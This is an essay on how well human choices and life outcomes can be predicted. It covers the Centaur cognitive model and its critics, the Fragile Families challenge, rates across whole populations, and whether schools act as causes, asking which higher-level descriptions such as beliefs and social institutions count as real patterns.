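Laboratory experiments provide the best measurements of how well anyone can predict individual choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected data from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, such as which of two slot machines to play. They turned each session into text and fine-tuned Llama, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far. They trained the resulting model, Centaur, on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

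They compared Centaur with 14 standard models, some of which resemble folk psychology with numbers added. In one, a player keeps an estimate V of what each machine pays and adjusts it after each reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V).

The player then picks machine 1 over machine 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−β(V₁ − V₂)]).

Here V acts like a belief about the machine, and β measures how strongly the player favors the machine with the higher estimated payout. If α is 0.5, β is 2.5 and both estimates start at 0.5, a single reward of 1 from machine 1 raises its estimate to 0.75 and the probability of choosing it again to 65%.

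The table gives the typical probability (a geometric average) that each model assigned to the choice a person actually made.

| Test | Standard models | Llama before fine-tuning | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 57% | 56% | 64% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 54% | 53% | 60% |
| A slot-machine task with a third machine | 38% | 54% | 66% |

Centaur beat the standard models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also predicted people's choices in logical reasoning better than Llama did, although its training data included no logical reasoning tasks. But people's choices remained hard to predict. In the task with a new story, people chose between two options at a time, so random guessing would score 50%.

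These figures probably understate how predictable people are in daily life, because experimenters choose problems on which people hesitate or differ, rather than easy ones such as whether to take £10 or £5.

### Did Centaur learn the tasks?

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison put the standard models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, but the comparison used one set of parameters for everyone.

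Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relied on statistical cues and did not understand the tasks. On four tasks, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer J. Centaur predicted less well but still beat the standard models on all four. Given only the list of past choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. The false order is weak evidence for this, because the text still showed that the participant had been pressing other keys, so a good predictor should also ignore the order.

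Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, using eight smaller models trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance without the instructions. When they also replaced what participants saw and won with vague phrases like "a shape" and "some points", the models did worse than chance. The models therefore depend heavily on the content of the experiments. This doesn't quite prove that past choices contain too little information, because nobody had trained these models to work from past choices alone.

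Oh and Gobet also found that model size made little difference on familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur. On 18 new experiments, the larger models did clearly better, but only three of the study's fourteen models beat the best model that had not been trained on human choices.

A model can also predict people's next moves well but play quite differently from them on its own. Suppose that one slot machine pays more often for fifty turns and then the other does. A rule that players repeat their last choice will be right on most turns, but a player who followed it might never switch. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this game using its own previous choices, it adapted only weakly after the change, and in some runs it never switched. In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did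 not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored and won about as much as people in that game, so it may match people on these summary measures but play differently.

### Beliefs, or only a pattern?

Centaur's success shows that people's choices contain regularities that the standard models miss, but not what produces them. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that it could just as easily fit data from creatures that remembered long lists better than short ones, which no serious theory of human memory allows. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that people can hold only three or four items in working memory, while Centaur has access to the whole session. Oh and Gobet agree that such models are not theories of the mind. They recommend using them to estimate how much of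 people's behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists can see where their theories fall short.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had approved of them. A language model suggested that people count the approvals and consult the best expert only to break a tie. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule did. The rule failed mainly when people chose the product with fewer approvals because a better expert had approved of it. The researchers therefore replaced it with a weighted average. A product's score is

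σ × (expert-weighted total) + (1 − σ) × (number of approvals),

where the four experts carry weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. Suppose that only the best expert approves of product A and only the two worst approve of product B. Product A scores 1, product B scores 2 − 1.625σ, and A wins if σ is above about 0.62. On Akaike's criterion, where lower is better, the original rule scored 181.7, the weighted average 71.7 and Centaur 72.5. In this experiment, then, a short description of whose opinion people trust, and how much, did as well as a network with 70 billion parameters.

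Finding the same preference at work in different tasks, as Bennett's unity condition requires, would be better evidence for desires. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 591 people each did several of twelve tasks, and a model was trained to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. The model did better than Centaur even when the two tasks were of different kinds, and the improvement depended on its being given that person's own earlier choices. But the gains were modest. When it predicted choices involving risk or delay from a different kind of task, the probability it gave to the person's actual choice was typically 49%, against 45% for Centaur and 48% for a language model with no training on human choices.

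Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that Centaur offers at best "behaviourist-style evidence" about a narrow part of cognition. That seems right, because a behaviourist, who explains actions by stimuli and rewards without mentioning the mind, could accept nearly all of this evidence. It gives little support to Fodor, since a network can predict choices whether or not the brain contains sentences, or to Churchland, since Centaur's training data described what people saw, chose and won, not what their neurons were doing.

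### Predicting how a life will go

Sociologists have also tried to predict what will happen to people over years. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams predicted six outcomes for American families with a fifteen-year-old child. The outcomes were the child's grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship and whether the family faced eviction, and whether the child's main carer lost a job or took job training. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, gathered from the child's birth to the age of nine.

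The organisers scored forecasts on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, using

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared error of giving everyone the average).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and only about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A simple model using four facts about each family did almost as well.

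The forecasters could have known something about the families' risks and still scored low. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns that R² is hard to compare between yes-or-no outcomes that differ in how common they are. About 6% of the families faced eviction, so a forecaster who predicted no evictions would be right 94% of the time and still score slightly below zero. If half the families had a 3% risk and half a 9% risk, a forecaster who knew every family's exact risk would score only 0.016, even though one half would be three times as likely to be evicted as the other.

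Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from a long-running study to find out why life outcomes are so hard to predict. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, they think the sources of unpredictability they found may apply widely, so even rich data and powerful algorithms would not guarantee accurate predictions. This is plausible for eviction, which may depend on a landlord's plans or on an illness that began after the last survey.

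Other outcomes are easier to predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports on people born in Britain in 1958 who wrote short essays as children. Language models that read the essays predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. According to the study, this doesn't reveal what connects the essays to the outcomes. *The AI interviewer* describes work in which Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a social survey nearly as reliably as the people themselves did two weeks later.

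An interview can therefore reveal a lot about someone's opinions, while a decade of records is little help in predicting whether they will lose their home. Folk psychology describes opinions, but people are rarely evicted because they want to be, so this difference doesn't count against it.

### Steady rates and unpredictable people

Rates are much easier to predict than individual cases. If a million families each have a 6% chance of eviction, independently of one another, about 60,000 will be evicted, typically give or take about 240. The relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of families, just as fluctuations in temperature shrink as the number of particles grows.

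Real populations are less steady than this, because events affect many people at once. The United States had between 3.5 and 3.7 million births every year from 2020 to 2024. Yet the total fell by about 70,000 between 2022 and 2023, whereas chance alone would typically have changed it by less than 3,000. Deaths on American roads rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 43,000 in 2021, and chance would account for only a few hundred of the increase.

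Random differences between people tend to cancel out in a large population, but that doesn't keep the risks themselves the same. A rate is a useful higher-level description only if its past values, or other facts at the same level, predict how it will change. Population forecasts come fairly close to meeting this condition. Next year's thirty-year-olds are this year's twenty-nine-year-olds, apart from deaths and migration, so demographers can make forecasts from the number of people at each age and the birth, death and migration rates, without knowing who anyone is. But those rates drift, so a forecast for next year is much more reliable than one for forty years ahead.

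### Are schools real causes?

Describing schools, firms or governments takes more than averages over people. Harold Kincaid, in a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's *Levels of Explanation*, argues that social levels are real but messy. Most of his evidence comes from research on exam results. Researchers explain a pupil's marks partly by facts about the pupil, such as their parents' education, and partly by facts about classrooms, schools and districts, such as teaching methods and how much freedom a school has.

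Some of these models use groups only to get the statistics right. Pupils in one class share a teacher, so their results are not independent. If m is the size of a class and ρ is the correlation between classmates' results, the uncertainty in an average is larger than it would be for independent pupils, and its variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 5.8, so 1,000 pupils provide about as much information as 170 independent ones. A researcher can make this correction without thinking that classes cause anything.

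Other models do treat schools as causes. Kincaid sees nothing mysterious in this, because the state of a school this year can affect a pupil next year, just as inflation can lead an investor to switch from bonds to shares. He also simulates data with built-in causal links between levels and recovers those links with a standard method. He describes the fit as very good, but one measure of misfit is 0.382, and researchers usually want it below about 0.08. Even with a good fit, a simulation could show only that the method can work, so evidence that schools matter has to come from real schools, especially from experiments that change how some of them are run.

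Kincaid calls the levels messy because they don't form a neat stack. A school, for example, includes policies, buildings and a budget as well as classrooms. He also doesn't think a social cause has to have a mind. Economists can treat a firm as an agent if its choices are consistent enough to predict further choices, without making any claims about what it thinks. One study he cites models private schools in rural Pakistan as choosing their quality and fees in this way. A firm might respond to a lost customer by cutting prices, improving its product or advertising. Because these are all ways of pursuing profit, such a firm also meets Bennett's unity condition to some extent.

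Methodological individualists hold that explanations of social events must ultimately refer to what individuals do, believe and want. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins argued in the 1950s that explaining inflation by full employment is incomplete, because it leaves out why employers and workers act in ways that raise prices. An individualist can similarly argue that a school policy affects pupils only through the teachers and officials who carry it out, so the policy seems to have no effect of its own.

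If the individualists' argument is a version of Kim's exclusion argument, it has the same weaknesses. But individualists are right that if we know how people respond, we can predict when a social regularity will fail, much as we can use knowledge of molecules to work out where the fluid equations stop working. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation between economic totals can break down when a government tries to exploit it, because people change their expectations.

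This is a reason to study individuals, but not to doubt that schools exist. Many of the facts that individualists rely on are themselves social, since nobody can be a teacher or an employer without institutions that give those roles their meaning. The Fragile Families results also suggest that social science would make little progress if it had to predict each person's outcomes first.

### Which descriptions pass?

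Descriptions of people's beliefs and desires are good at predicting what someone will try to do when the options differ clearly in how well they serve that person's aims. They are less accurate when the options are almost equally good, and they are little help in predicting exact words or movements. This accuracy is enough to make beliefs real patterns in Dennett's sense, but it doesn't show whether they correspond to separate structures in the brain, or how finely we can distinguish one belief from another. The thermostat's desires don't count as real patterns, even though they predict its behavior perfectly, because a simpler rule predicts the same behavior.

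"This family has a 9% risk of eviction" can be accurate as a description of families like this one, even though it is nearly useless for predicting whether this particular family will lose its home. Birth rates and accident rates can be predicted accurately for a whole country over a few years, unless something like a pandemic intervenes. A school's policies can count as causes of its pupils' average marks if experiments support this, even if we can't use them to predict how a given pupil will do.

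These descriptions are all less closed than the description of the fluid in Wallace's box. An illness can upset a person's plans, for example, and a new law can change how an industry behaves. But we can still test whether each description predicts new cases better than chance and better than any simpler description. Descriptions that use beliefs or birth rates pass that test for many questions, but we have to make the case for each social cause separately.
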